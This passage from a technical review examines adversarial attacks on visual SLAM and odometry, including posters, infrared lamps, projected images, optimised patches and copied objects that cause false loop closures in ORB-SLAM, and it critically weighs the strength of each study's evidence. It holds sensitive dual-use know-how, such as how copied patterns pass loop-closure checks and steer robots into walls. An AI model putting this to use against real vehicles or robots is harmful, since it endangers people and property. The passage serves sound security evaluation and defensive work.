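| Car | Warehouse | 11.51 | 20.19 | 1.8 |
| Car | City centre | 9.92 | 14.22 | 1.4 |
| Car | Parking garage | 7.55 | 13.09 | 1.7 |
| Robot | Corridor | 1.52 | 7.02 | 4.6 |
| Robot | Office | 1.37 | 3.26 | 2.4 |
| Robot | Library | 2.59 | 5.81 | 2.2 |
| Robot | Classroom | 1.46 | 5.96 | 4.1 |
| Robot | Shopping mall | 2.19 | 4.77 | 2.2 |
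| Recording | KITTI | 3.37 | 14.50 | 4.3 |
| Recording | RobotCar | 8.11 | 15.24 | 1.9 |
| Recording | 4Seasons, countryside | 3.22 | 11.59 | 3.6 |
| Recording | Complex Urban | 9.30 | 31.05 | 3.3 |
| Recording | 4Seasons, garage | 1.60 | 8.37 | 5.2 |

The error rose in every row. On the car, it rose most in the rural area and the warehouse. Chen and colleagues attribute this to sparse texture, because the software took more features from the poster when few others were in view. This fits the vote counting above. In the corridor, which was less than 3 metres wide, the estimated position was at one point 19.27 metres from the true one. ORB-SLAM2 and pl-SVO lost tracking altogether there.

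The largest relative change was for DynaSLAM on the KITTI recording, where the error rose from 3.25 to 23.20 metres. Chen and colleagues report this in their abstract as errors of "up to 713%", but that figure is the ratio of the two errors, and the increase was about 614%. DynaSLAM's defence against moving objects did not help because a roadside poster does not move.

In a further test, Chen and colleagues had the robot use ORB-SLAM3's position estimates to drive to a destination 8.5 metres away along a straight corridor 2 metres wide. Without a patch, it drove straight there. With a patch on a rubbish bin beside its path, the map showed the corridor ahead as curved, and the robot turned towards the wall. The recorded path crosses the line of the wall, which they count as a collision.

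### How much the poster results prove

The first reason for caution is that the car's errors were large even without posters. Its scenes were only 20 to 80 metres long, so the error of 13.92 metres in the rural one was at least 17% of the distance driven. Good odometry with a camera and an inertial sensor, at the 0.5% drift that Cadena and colleagues gave, would be off by 0.4 metres after 80 metres. Even at the best of the five sites, the error without posters was 7.55 metres, twice the width of a traffic lane. The posters therefore worsened a system that was already useless for driving, and the car tests are weak evidence of how they would affect a well-tuned one.

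Chen and colleagues do not explain the poor clean runs. One possible factor is the structured-light camera, which measures depth by projecting an infrared pattern. This method works best indoors and at short range.

The robot's clean errors were smaller, but 1.52 metres is still large for spaces 5 to 20 metres long. ORB-SLAM3 with stereo and inertial sensors averages 3.5 cm on the indoor drone flights described earlier. The corridor result is still more persuasive than the car results, because a more than fourfold increase is hard to explain by ordinary variation. On the public recordings, ORB-SLAM3 had lower clean errors in several cases, and its errors also increased greatly under attack. However, the researchers pasted the posters into those images, so the test left out printing, glare and the camera's response to a real object.

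Chen and colleagues report neither the number of runs nor the spread between them for these figures. Their evaluation of a defence lists errors under attack for some of the same sites again, and the two sets often disagree. For ORB-SLAM3, they are close in the corridor (7.02 and 7.64 metres) but not in the library (5.81 and 10.31). For pl-SVO in the parking garage, the error with posters is 21.51 metres in one set and 4.09 in the other, well below the 13.32 metres without any poster. They also write that all five systems lost tracking on the public recordings, but their results show losses for only three. Differences this large make small increases in the table uninterpretable. The general direction of the results is more reliable because it holds across five systems and fifteen scenes.

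Weather and traffic also limit the effect. With fewer than five moving objects in view, the posters raised ORB-SLAM3's error from 3.26 to 16.06 metres. With more than ten, the error was already 13.20 metres without posters and rose only to 14.05 with them. In heavy rain, ORB-SLAM2 and DynaSLAM lost tracking with or without a poster. The researchers attribute the weaker effect in such conditions to the patch being hard to see. They also acknowledge that the effect may fade once the victim leaves its expected path, because it then sees the poster from a position they had not planned for.

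Finally, Chen and colleagues call the posters unnoticeable but report no test of whether people notice them. The wall test compares one described run with a patch to one without. It shows that a distorted map can steer a robot into a wall, but not how often a poster would cause this.

### Infrared lights in a car park

Identical lights can cause the same slipping as identical dots. In *I Can See the Light* (2021), Wang, Yao and colleagues used infrared lamps, which many cameras record as magenta spots and most people cannot see. Of the 200 people surveyed, seven could see this type of infrared light. The paper shares two authors with the AoR work, so the two results are not fully independent.

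The researchers installed 74 blinking infrared lamps in an indoor car park and drove a Lincoln MKZ equipped for autonomous driving through it. ORB-SLAM2 computed the car's path from the cameras. The lamps stood out from the dim background, so the software selected them as features, and because they looked alike, it matched one lamp with another. The estimated path, which was smooth and close to the true one without the lamps, broke into disconnected pieces, one of which led up into the air. The car needed six interventions in about 0.27 miles (430 metres).

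Wang and colleagues report no trajectory error in metres for this test, so its severity cannot be compared with the AoR figures. They also derive conditions under which switching the lamps would turn the estimated path in a chosen direction, but the experiment does not test this because it produced a broken path rather than a controlled one.

The experiments covered a narrow set of conditions. The team had permission to work in a private car park, and they concede that staff might notice someone installing the lamps or find them afterwards. The car travelled at 4 to 5 miles per hour without satellite positioning, which could correct its path outdoors. They worked mainly at night because the infrared light in sunlight makes the result unpredictable.

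Above all, the attack requires a camera that can see infrared. *Invisible Reflections* (2024), a study of infrared laser attacks on traffic-sign recognition, notes that commercial cameras typically have a filter that blocks infrared, while some autonomous vehicles use cameras without one to see better in the dark. Wang and colleagues agree that a filter would stop their attack, but object that it would add $100 to $150 to a camera costing about $1,000 and weaken its night vision. The attack is not a concern for an indoor robot with a filtered camera.

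### Moving or hiding the points a robot relies on

SLAMTricker, a framework by Xu and colleagues, first analyses a recording of the victim's route to find moments when the position estimate depends on a few clustered map points. At those moments, an attacker needs to interfere with only a small area. They tested it on ORB-SLAM2, ORB-SLAM3 and DynaSLAM with four public datasets, and on a small ground robot running ORB-SLAM3. One of SLAMTricker's four attacks causes false loop closures, while the other three act on tracking and local mapping.

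The first of these attacks shifts the estimated position by moving many matched features the same way. Local mapping could correct the error, but it runs only on new keyframes, and a stationary robot stores hardly any. A car may wait 60 to 90 seconds at a red light, which is 600 to 900 frames at KITTI's frame rate. In a test on the 4Seasons dataset, a truck carrying patterned panels crept forward in front of a waiting car. As the features on the truck moved, the stationary car's estimated position drifted.

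In the physical version, the researchers projected a picture onto a wall, left it still until its features had entered the map, and then moved it to the right. The robot's estimated position shifted sideways, and when the robot tried to correct its course it hit the wall on its left. In *Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks on vSLAM-Based Autonomous Drones*, Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues use projected video against drones that use ORB-SLAM3.

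The second attack forces relocalisation by hiding features. On a suburban highway from KITTI, a single obstacle covered seven of the 16 valid pairs of map points and image features, and the system had to relocalise with only nine left. That frame was already fragile, with far fewer points than the 50 that the original ORB-SLAM requires of a keyframe. The framework is designed to find such weak moments, so the result is weak evidence of what an obstacle would do at an ordinary point of the route.

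The effect also depends on how the features are distributed. In EuRoC, a dataset recorded by a drone in a dark industrial hall, most map points lay on the bright windows, so covering a few windows was enough. In the physical test, a second robot carrying white paper overtook the victim in a corridor and drove ahead of it, leaving fewer than 10 map points in view. The victim took about 12 seconds to recover its position.

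The third attack removes points from the map by exploiting the rule that deletes a new point if tracking finds it too rarely. The software uses the camera's position to predict where a point should be visible but ignores obstacles such as a parked van, so every frame in which the van hides the point counts as a failure to find it. In one highway keyframe, the framework identified 20 clustered points out of 56 as targets that two obstacles could cover. For simplicity, the researchers simulated a white van, which also hid points outside the target group, and the number of map points fell from 56 to 21.

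Their physical test of this attack added points instead. They placed a traffic cone and a patterned whiteboard in view for a robot's second pass through a laboratory with bare white walls. These objects supplied so many new map points that the place no longer resembled its stored version, and the robot missed a true loop closure.

A white van ahead of a car and a cone in a laboratory are also everyday obstacles. If one obstacle can make a robot lose track of its position, ordinary traffic will sooner or later do the same, and an operator can look for such weak spots on a route without assuming an attack. The main difference with an attacker who knows the route is that they can choose when it happens.

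Xu and colleagues repeated each attack 20 times per condition. Shifting the position worked about equally well across datasets and image resolutions, because it depends on the share of map points that move, not on their number. Forced relocalisation succeeded more often when there were fewer map points. They simulated higher speeds by dropping frames from recorded video to speed it up two and three times. This reduces the overlap between frames as real speed would, but adds no motion blur or vibration, so it is weak evidence of how the attacks would work on a fast vehicle.

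All the attacks assume that the attacker can predict the victim's route, and Xu and colleagues expect them to work less well if the robot departs from it. They tested the attacks under moderate lighting changes and some obstruction by people, but not in strong sunlight, rain or crowds. All three target systems rely on sparse features, a limited number of distinct points per image, and the results do not extend to systems that use every pixel or a learned map. Xu and colleagues also consider the attacks unsuitable for places where features are scattered across the whole image, because a small set of objects cannot cover or move enough of them.

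## Attacks on learned odometry, features and pose estimators

The posters and projected pictures worked against ORB features, which follow fixed rules that anyone can read in public code. A neural network's rules can't be read this way, but an attacker with a copy of the network can calculate how to mislead it.

A network is a long chain of simple operations, and a computer can work out how the output changes when any number in the chain changes. Developers rely on this in training: they calculate how each internal weight affects the error and adjust the weights to reduce it. An attacker leaves the weights alone, calculates how each pixel affects the error, and changes the pixels to increase it. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

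$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x J(x,y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ the correct answer and $J$ the network's error. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that increases the error, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel. A stronger version, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and, after each one, trims any pixel's total change that exceeds $\epsilon$ back to that limit.

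The direction of the pixel changes matters far more than their size. Suppose an output depends equally strongly on each of the 307,200 pixels of a 640 × 480 image. If every pixel changes by the same amount in its harmful direction, the total effect is 307,200 times that of one pixel. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically only about 550 times as large (the square root of 307,200). Real networks are less regular, but random noise is still a poor test of what an attacker can do.

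### From one image to a whole route

A pattern on a wall cannot change from frame to frame to suit the camera. One pattern has to work at every distance and angle from which the robot sees it. Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, dealt with this by calculating how a given pattern $P$ would look in each frame $I$:

$$A(I,P) = H(P)\cdot(I^1 - I^0) + I^0$$

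$H$ warps the pattern to the camera's viewpoint. $I^0$ and $I^1$ are the same frame with the patterned surface all black and all white, respectively, so each pixel of the pattern stays within the range that print could produce in that light. The whole calculation is differentiable, so the gradient of an error at the end of a route can propagate back through every frame to their shared pattern.

The attacker then looks for the pattern that pushes the end of the estimated path as far as possible from the true one, added up over $N$ routes:

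$$P^{*}=\arg\max_{P}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|\,q\Big(\prod_{t}\hat\delta_{i,t}(P)\Big)-q\Big(\prod_{t}\delta_{i,t}\Big)\right\|$$

Here $\delta_{i,t}$ is the camera's true motion between frames $t$ and $t+1$ of route $i$, and $\hat\delta_{i,t}(P)$ is the network's estimate of that motion with the pattern in view. Multiplying the motions together gives the camera's final pose, and $q$ extracts its position. With $N=1$, the pattern is fitted to a single known route. A pattern fitted to many routes must rely on something they have in common, so it may also work on routes the attacker has never recorded. Researchers call such a pattern universal.

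Small errors become useful to an attacker when the estimated motions are chained together, because they can accumulate. Suppose a drone flies 10 metres straight ahead in 60 frames, and the estimated change in heading is wrong by 1 degree in every frame. If the errors go left and right at random, the final estimated position is typically about 0.8 metres off. If they all go the same way, the estimated path curves through 60 degrees and ends about 5 metres from the drone's true position. Chawla and colleagues had already attacked learned pose estimation in 2022, but on single pairs of images, where errors cannot accumulate.

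Nemcovsky and colleagues optimised the pattern to cause errors along the whole route, not only at its end. One version of their objective summed the error at every point, measured from the start, and another also counted every shorter stretch within the route. The first worked better on the routes used to make the pattern and the second on new ones, presumably because a pattern that causes errors on every stretch depends less on any one starting point.

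### A patch against learned visual odometry

The attack targeted TartanVO, a learned odometry network for a single camera. The experiments used the true size of each step, so the errors come from the network's estimates of direction and rotation. They included 100 simulated flights of about 10 metres in a city scene, with the pattern on the side of a building like a large advertisement. They also included 48 recorded flights of a small drone, about 1.56 metres each, in an indoor arena where a motion-capture system measured the true path.

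The table gives the error at the end of a flight as a share of the distance flown. The errors without the pattern are calculated from the paper's reported ratios.

| Test | Share of image covered | Error without pattern | Error with pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, pattern made for that one route | 22% | 26% | 103% |
| Simulated, one pattern for all routes | 22% | 26% | 80% |
| Simulated, new routes | 22% | 26% | 61% |
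| Simulated, new routes, smaller pattern | 10% | 26% | 48% |
| Simulated, new routes, smallest pattern | 7.5% | 26% | 31% |
| Simulated, odometry steering the drone | not given | 63% | 71% |
| Recorded flights, pattern made for that one route | 9% | 15% | 34% |
| Recorded flights, one pattern for all routes | 9% | 15% | 22% |
| Recorded flights, new routes | 9% | 15% | 19% |

Random patterns gave a slightly lower error than no pattern, and so did the best pattern with its pixels shuffled, so the damage came from the arrangement of the pixels. The damage fell quickly as the pattern got smaller, and the largest pattern was a square 30 metres on a side. On new recorded flights, a pattern covering 9% of the image raised the error from 23 centimetres to roughly 30.

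The "new routes" were also similar to the original ones. The simulated flights began at ten points on a circle about 9 metres in radius, all facing the same wall from about 50 metres away, and a new route started from a different point on that circle. The pattern was not tested on another street.

Nemcovsky and colleagues claim to be the first to show that a patch in the scene can greatly increase the error of a visual odometry model. The patch has to work as a physical object would, but they did not print it. For the recorded flights, they marked out an area of a flat screen at the edge of the arena and inserted the pattern into the images afterwards, as Chen and colleagues did with their posters in the public driving recordings.

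The row in which the odometry steers the drone is the closest to a robot in use, but it provides the weakest evidence. In those ten 45-metre flights, a simple path-following program used TartanVO's position to choose each move. Without any pattern, the position was off by about 28 metres at the end, and the pattern added about 3.5 metres. Because the navigation system was so inaccurate without the pattern, these flights don't support the conclusion that a patch could put a vehicle on a collision course, though that conclusion may be right. TartanVO also has no map or loop closing. The researchers expect errors in odometry to corrupt a SLAM map but did not test a SLAM system.

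### Noise in the images of GCN-SLAM

Gkeka and colleagues tested GCN-SLAM with their black-box attack. They calculated the gradient on an image classifier, InceptionResNetV2, and added the resulting noise to the frames of five indoor recordings. They varied $\epsilon$ from 0.005 to 0.30. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, an $\epsilon$ of 0.10 changes each pixel by up to about 25 of 255 brightness levels, which is visible as grain.

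With that strength on every frame, Gkeka and colleagues measured the following.

| Recording | Error, clean (m) | Error, attacked (m) | Frames untracked, clean | Frames untracked, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning on the spot (360) | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0% | 76% |
| Floor | 0.33 | 0.47 | 14% | 27% |
| Desk | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0% | 0% |
| Two desks | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Room | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0% | 39% |

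The desk recordings are least affected. The researchers attribute this to small camera movements and a view full of objects, which matches the earlier finding that posters do most harm where there is little else to track.

The attacker does not need to alter every frame. In one variant, Gkeka and colleagues added noise only when the previous frame had taken longer to process than the recent average, reasoning that the software was then already struggling to find a pose. On the room recording, this affected 39% of the frames and produced an error of 0.61 metres, almost the same as the 0.63 metres from attacking them all. Much of the error appeared well after the attacked stretches had ended. The paper counts the attack as black-box, but the attacker must be able to read the robot's processing times and write to its image stream, which is more access than an outsider would normally have. Restricting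 the noise to the rectangles where an object detector found something produced an error of 0.62 metres on the same recording, with about a quarter of the pixels changed in the frames that contained objects.

The robot's depth camera was far more sensitive. When the researchers applied the noise to the depth images, GCN-SLAM did not estimate a single pose.

Noise calculated to confuse a photo classifier also disrupts a feature detector, which is odd. Gkeka and colleagues explain that the noise creates clusters of false features in flat areas, and that these appear in different places in each frame, so matching fails. But any noise that changes from frame to frame might do this. Swapping the classifier made no difference, nor did using the stronger multi-step method, and the attack became weaker when they steered the noise towards the same wrong label in every frame. They report no run with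 random noise of the same strength, which would have shown how much the gradient contributed. In *Failure or Drift?*, Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026) found that random noise alone stopped ORB-SLAM2 from returning any usable path on a driving recording.

Individual results also need caution. On the two-desk recording, with noise only on detected objects, the system lost 92% of the frames at the weakest setting ($\epsilon$ of 0.005) but none at a setting ten times stronger. DXSLAM, a second system with learned features, lost 97% of the desk frames under attack at an $\epsilon$ of 0.10, but it lost 66% of them without any attack.

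### A background that looks the same from every side

*Kaleidoscopic Background Attack* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes a physical test, which the odometry study lacked. It targets networks that estimate camera poses from a few photographs of an object on a flat surface. The background fills much of the frame in these photographs, and the networks depend on it.

The background is a disc made of twelve identical slices, so a camera that moves 30 degrees around it sees the same background again. Five cameras spaced evenly around the disc are 72 degrees apart, which is 12 degrees more than two slices, so the background looks as if neighbouring cameras were only 12 degrees apart. No two of the five appear further apart than that. This is perceptual aliasing at tabletop scale, and producing it requires no gradient computation.

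The gradient comes in when the researchers optimise the picture on the slice. Their ideal objective compares the estimated orientations of two cameras, $a$ and $b$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{i=1}^{3}\frac{r_i^{a}\cdot r_i^{b}}{\|r_i^{a}\|\,\|r_i^{b}\|}$$

where $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ are the directions of a camera's three axes. The sum reaches its maximum of 3 when the network assigns both cameras the same orientation. Some newer networks, such as DUSt3R and MASt3R, output a 3D position for every pixel instead of an orientation, so the researchers maximised a close substitute: the agreement between the directions in which those positions increase across the disc.

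They optimised the slice on DUSt3R alone, printed the discs, and photographed 24 objects on them with five cameras. The other five networks in the table are black-box targets. The figures are the share of camera pairs whose relative rotation was estimated to within 15 degrees of the true value.

| Network | Ordinary tabletop | Kaleidoscope of tabletop texture | Optimised kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|
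| DUSt3R | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| MASt3R | 99% | 45% | 6% |
| Ray Diffusion | 79% | 29% | 6% |
| Ray Regression | 79% | 27% | 10% |
| RelPose++ | 57% | 30% | 20% |
| PoseDiffusion | 64% | 19% | 14% |

With the optimised disc, the estimated camera positions for all five pictures nearly coincided. The evidence is better than for most attacks in this field because it comes from real prints and cameras and includes five networks that the attackers had not optimised against.

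Ding and colleagues also tested symmetry and optimisation separately and together in simulation. DUSt3R got 97% of the pairs right on the ordinary texture, 46% with symmetry alone, 59% with optimisation alone and 22% with both. It got 89% to 97% right on woven fabric and ordinary tile patterns, so a tiled floor is a weak attack on this kind of network.

Successive frames from a moving robot differ by a small turn, and a pattern that repeats every 30 degrees creates little ambiguity about a turn of one degree. The weakness would probably matter more in relocalisation and loop closing, where the software has to compare two distant views. The study tested no SLAM system, and its main results come from a disc that fills most of the background.

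### Learned features, matchers and whole systems

Pao, Lai and Lin (2024), in *Adversarial Patch for 3D Local Feature Extractor*, attacked SuperPoint, one of the best-known learned feature detectors. They inserted two patches into pairs of images so that one patch in the first image would match the other in the second. To measure the effect, they estimated the mapping between the images from nearest-neighbour matches with RANSAC and counted how often the mapping placed an image corner within 3 pixels of its true position.

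The plain chessboard that Pao and colleagues used as a baseline beat most of the patterns they optimised. With medium-sized patches, the share of correct corners fell from 51% to 39% for the chessboard, compared with 48% and 51% for two patterns optimised from scratch and 33% for one optimised from a chessboard. A larger chessboard reduced the share to 13%. They suggest that SuperPoint is sensitive to chessboards because its developers first trained it on similar synthetic shapes.

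The researchers tested the same two medium patterns on SIFT, a hand-designed descriptor. The share of correct corners fell from 59% to 54% with one pattern and 55% with the other. The learned features lost more under the same attack, but the comparison favors SIFT because the researchers chose both patterns for their effect on SuperPoint.

They did not test a learned matcher. *LightGlue* (2023) describes one that processes all the points of both images together, estimates its own confidence, and discards points that seem to have no counterpart. That should help with a single repeated dot, because its neighbouring points differ from those around the original, but less with a copied region, where the neighbouring points are copied too. Nobody appears to have published an attack on LightGlue as of October 2026.

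The same seems to hold for complete systems such as DROID-SLAM, MASt3R-SLAM and those built on VGGT, a large network that computes camera poses, depth and 3D points from a set of images in one pass. This is probably because few people have tried, since attacks exist on networks of the same kind, such as MASt3R (see the table above). MASt3R-SLAM adds loop closing and global optimisation, which might limit some of the error or spread it.

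Song, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe the attack in *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* as the first on VGGT. Calculating new noise for every scene is slow, and a single fixed noise pattern for all images failed against VGGT. They therefore trained a second network to take the images and immediately produce noise coordinated across the views. Its training objective shrinks VGGT's reconstructed points towards a single location. They report that the attack severely degrades VGGT on scenes that the second network had not seen. *AdvSplat* (2026) reports a similar collapse in networks that build a 3D scene model directly from images, using full access to their weights. Both attacks alter the image files, so an attacker targeting a robot would need access to its software.

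### Lost tracking against silent drift

Thomas and colleagues compared how classical and learned systems fail on poor-quality images. They did not test images designed to mislead the systems, so their results do not show how either kind responds to an attack.

The experiments covered three single-camera systems, each run on the first KITTI recording and on versions of it with added noise, blur, fog, rain, snow and poor light. ORB-SLAM2 represents the classical approach. DPVO is a learned odometry system that tracks small image patches through nearby frames and has no loop closing. DROID-SLAM estimates matches across the whole image and optimises the entire path, including loop closures.

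ORB-SLAM2 returned a usable path in 62 of 101 runs on altered images. DPVO and DROID-SLAM returned a path in every run, but their error often exceeded 100 metres under the more realistic kinds of image damage. Thomas and colleagues point out that lost tracking alerts the robot to relocalise or switch to another sensor, while silent drift gives no comparable warning.

The learned systems were already inaccurate on long drives in good conditions, which explains some of that drift. On the eleven clean KITTI recordings, the median error was 8.2 metres for ORB-SLAM2, 64.9 for DPVO and 82.0 for DROID-SLAM, although ORB-SLAM2 had one run with an error of 518 metres. The count of 62 usable paths may also slightly overstate ORB-SLAM2's performance, since the test counts any non-empty path that can be compared with the true path, however short. All the altered images come from one route, with one run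 per condition.

The study also suggests that digital noise may be a poor substitute for physical conditions. DPVO was more accurate than DROID-SLAM in 30 of 43 comparisons that altered the image without accounting for scene depth, but DROID-SLAM was more accurate in all 33 that did account for it. Results on real recordings matched those more realistic simulations for rain and winter, but not for evening light. If the choice of simulation can reverse the ranking of two systems for rain or darkness, a ranking based on altered pixels is weak evidence of how they would rank against printed patterns.

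### Whether learned front-ends are more fragile

Learned models are more convenient to attack because the attacker can use the gradient instead of trial and error, and the weights of most research models are public. The *Kornia* test, however, used the same kind of gradient to calculate false matches for SIFT. ORB's bit comparisons give no useful gradient, since a small change in brightness usually flips no bits, but AoR's roadside posters still raised the errors of ORB-based systems with patterns that exploit the matching rule directly.

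The sizes of the effects also don't show whether learned or classical front-ends are more vulnerable, because the poster and odometry tests differed too much in patterns, scenes and clean errors. No study seems to have run the same physical attack against a classical and a learned front-end inside one SLAM system, which would answer the question. The SuperPoint comparison suggests that learned features are weaker, but it used flat digital images and patterns chosen to work against those features.

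The front-end's output probably matters more than whether a network produced it. GCN-SLAM still counts matches, and under attack it often lost tracking, which the robot can notice, but a network that outputs only a pose has no matches to count. DPVO and DROID-SLAM lie between the two because they assign each match a confidence and use it as a weight in the optimisation. Thomas and colleagues warn against treating these weights as the probability that the path is right, because the networks learn them only to improve the pose estimate. An attacker with a copy of the network could also optimise a pattern to mislead the system while keeping its confidence high, although none of these studies tried this.

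## Attacks that create false loop closures

A wrong match in tracking usually moves the estimated position by centimetres, so an attacker needs many frames to build up a large error. A false loop closure can, in one step, move the position by the full distance between two places. ORB-SLAM therefore puts every loop candidate through several checks. These checks work well against accidental resemblance, but an object copied into two places can pass all of them because the camera sees the same arrangement of corners in both.

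### The checks in ORB-SLAM2

ORB-SLAM2 uses the loop checks of the original 2015 system. It starts by comparing the visual words of the new keyframe with those of the stored ones. Each image becomes a list of weights, one per word, which add up to 1. A word weighs more if it was rare in the images from which the developers built the vocabulary. The similarity of two images with weights $v$ and $w$ is

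$$s(v,w)=1-\frac{1}{2}\sum_i|v_i-w_i|=\sum_i\min(v_i,w_i)$$

which is the share of the weight that the images have in common. Suppose a poster supplies 30% of the weight in a picture of corridor A, and an identical poster supplies 30% in a picture of corridor B. The similarity is then about 0.3 even if nothing else in the corridors matches. In practice it is somewhat lower, because noise assigns some corners of the second poster to different words.

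The software sets the threshold for this score separately for each new keyframe. It scores the keyframe against its neighbours, the keyframes with which it shares map points, and drops any candidate that scores below the lowest of them. The threshold can be low, because a neighbour taken from another angle may share only a small part of the view. The word groups of Fei and colleagues do not help against a copied poster, because it has the same groups as the original.

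The next check is for agreement over time. Three keyframes in a row must each produce a candidate, and those candidates must be neighbours in the map. A single chance resemblance fails this check. But a robot driving past a poster photographs it in several successive keyframes, and the map holds several keyframes of the other copy of the poster. All three candidates then depend on the same object, like the three views of the vending machine in the earlier example, so the second and third add almost no evidence.

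The software then tests the geometry. It matches corners that already have a 3D position in the map and uses RANSAC to find one movement that carries the points of one place onto those of the other. Say corner $k$ sits at $P_k$ on the poster, and $T_A$ and $T_B$ describe where the two copies hang. The corner's positions in the two corridors are

$$X_k=T_A P_k,\qquad Y_k=T_B P_k,\qquad\text{so}\qquad Y_k=T_B T_A^{-1}X_k$$

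The same movement, $T_B T_A^{-1}$, fits every corner on the poster, apart from measurement error. Any three corners that do not lie on a line are enough to determine it, so the pattern can even be flat. The alignment between the posters is correct, but it does not prove that they are the same poster, because the positions of the corners contain no information about how many copies exist. With a single camera, the software also has to solve for scale, so copies of different sizes would align too.

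Finally, the software uses the alignment to project map points from the stored place and its neighbours into the new image, and looks for more matches near the predicted pixels. ORB-SLAM2's public code requires 20 matches that support the alignment and 40 in total after this search. The total includes any further corners that the search matches on the poster. Elsewhere, points from corridor A project onto the walls of corridor B and have no match, but the software ignores them. If 500 map points project into the image and 45 of them match, all on the poster, the candidate passes. This leniency is reasonable because many old points also fail to match in a true loop, where the light may have changed, something may block the view or the camera may be in a different spot.

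### What ORB-SLAM3 changed

ORB-SLAM3 takes the three stored keyframes most similar to the new one, whatever their scores, and uses geometry to decide which are real matches. It is stricter when matching corners to map points. If several corners in the search area resemble a map point, the software drops the match unless the best is clearly better than the second best. This removes many matches on a pattern that repeats within itself, such as a sheet of identical dots, but not those on a picture whose details all differ and which appears once in each place.

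Campos and colleagues also moved the agreement check to the end. Waiting for three consecutive keyframes delayed some true loops and missed others, so ORB-SLAM3 first looks for two more keyframes already in the map that support the same alignment, and waits for new ones only if it finds too few. These stored keyframes come from the same stretch of the route and are likely to show the same object. The change lets the system accept both true and false loops sooner.

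With an inertial sensor, ORB-SLAM3 estimates the direction of gravity and rejects any loop closure that would tilt the map. A false match between two posters hung straight on upright walls would not tilt the map, so this check does not catch it.

Neither version compares the proposed loop with how far the robot could have drifted since it was last there. ROVER makes a similar comparison. Yu and colleagues remark that most research has gone into retrieving candidates and very little into verifying them. Newer pipelines have the same problem. *Topometric Autonomous Vehicle Localization by Combining Visual Embeddings and Feed-Forward 3D Models* describes how a network that computes 3D structure from retrieved images can produce plausible poses in the wrong part of the map.

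### Why a few dozen matches can be enough

For an attack on tracking to succeed, false matches that agree with each other have to outnumber the correct ones. Loop closing lacks this protection when the robot is in a new place, because the current image has no correct matches with any stored keyframe. The correct result is then to detect no loop, but matches can only count as evidence for a loop.

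Suppose the software finds 60 matches between the new keyframe and a stored one, 25 of them on a copied poster and 35 scattered at random. The chance that three randomly chosen matches all lie on the poster is about $(25/60)^3\approx 0.072$. RANSAC needs 62 random draws for a 99% chance of picking three poster matches at least once, and ORB-SLAM2 allows up to 300. The resulting alignment fits 25 matches, more than the 20 required.

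Clutter still helps protect against the attack at the first check, because a poster that supplies only 5% of the word weight adds 0.05 to the similarity score. Spreading corners over the image also helps. This protection is weakest where walls are plain.

### Perceptual Aliasing++

Ikram, Khaliq, Anjum and Hussain tested such a copied pattern in *Perceptual Aliasing++* (IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters, 2022). According to *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation*, the attack uses a simple, highly textured patch that works digitally or physically, and it was highly effective at creating false loop closures in ORB-SLAM. These distorted the map and led to severe localisation and navigation failures. Xu and colleagues report that the patch passed all of ORB-SLAM's geometric checks in indoor environments. Kim, Urschler and colleagues describe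 the same patch placed at different points of a physical scene in *Attacking the Loop* (2023).

This is what one would expect from the checks, and the attacker doesn't need to know the software's internals. But none of the four papers gives a success rate, a number of trials or the size of the patch. Li and Shang (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation*, say that the attack targets the back-end's optimisation as well as feature matching, as its full title also indicates, but none of the four papers names the robust back-ends the attack faced. The descriptions are good evidence that a physical patch can cause a false loop in ORB-SLAM, but they don't show how often this would happen.

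Ikram and colleagues proposed giving friendly robots a database of sample images of the attack so that they can reject the false loop closures it creates. This defence requires pictures of the patch in advance, so it does not help a robot that meets an unfamiliar pattern.

### Two streets that look nothing alike

The two places where the copied object appears do not have to look alike. *SoK (2022)*, a survey of sensor attacks on robotic vehicles that shares several authors with the SLAMTricker paper, includes a small experiment on ORB-SLAM2 with its default settings and KITTI driving images. The new keyframe showed a T-junction and the stored one showed a straight road. The researchers added patches to both images and copied some objects from one to the other. ORB-SLAM2 matched 34 pairs of corners, accepted a loop closure and moved the vehicle's estimated position to the straight road.

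The 34 matches are fewer than the 40 that the code requires at the end, so the count probably comes from the earlier matching by visual words. The experiment is one example in a simulator, and the survey calls for physical tests and more measurements. Xu and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the same kind of patches, and the false loop also filled the map with wrong points. They concluded that patches this conspicuous were impractical in the real world.

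### SLAMTricker's illusion-creating attack

Xu and colleagues start with places that already resemble each other, so that less conspicuous changes are needed. Their framework searches a recording of the route for pairs of keyframes from different places that share many matches, but too few to trigger a loop closure. A small addition to both places can then trigger one. An operator could run the same search on a robot's own map to find where it is most likely to confuse two places, with or without an attacker.

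One attack, tested on the 4Seasons driving dataset, added a truck with patterned panels to the images of two places. At a three-way junction, ORB-SLAM2 falsely detected a return to the other place and moved its estimate of the vehicle's position there.

The physical test used the small ground robot running ORB-SLAM3 in an outdoor corridor with large white walls. The robot drove past one area, then took a roundabout route to a similar one. Without interference, ORB-SLAM3 traced the path accurately. When the researchers put a whiteboard with the same mosaic markings in both areas, ORB-SLAM3 closed a false loop, placed the robot back in the first area and produced a wrong map. White walls have few corners, so the board supplied much of the visual detail in both views. This is the most direct evidence among these studies because the camera recorded physical objects and the false loop corrupted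 the map.

The attack worked less well on the EuRoC and TUM datasets. The paper attributes this to each dataset having been recorded in a single hall, where it is hard to find two different places that look similar, but its appendix describes TUM as covering various indoor scenes. Small spaces probably also hinder the attack because ORB-SLAM excludes keyframes that share map points with the current one from its loop candidates, and in one hall many keyframes share them. They probably also limit its effect, because a false loop cannot shift the robot's estimated position by more than the size of the room.

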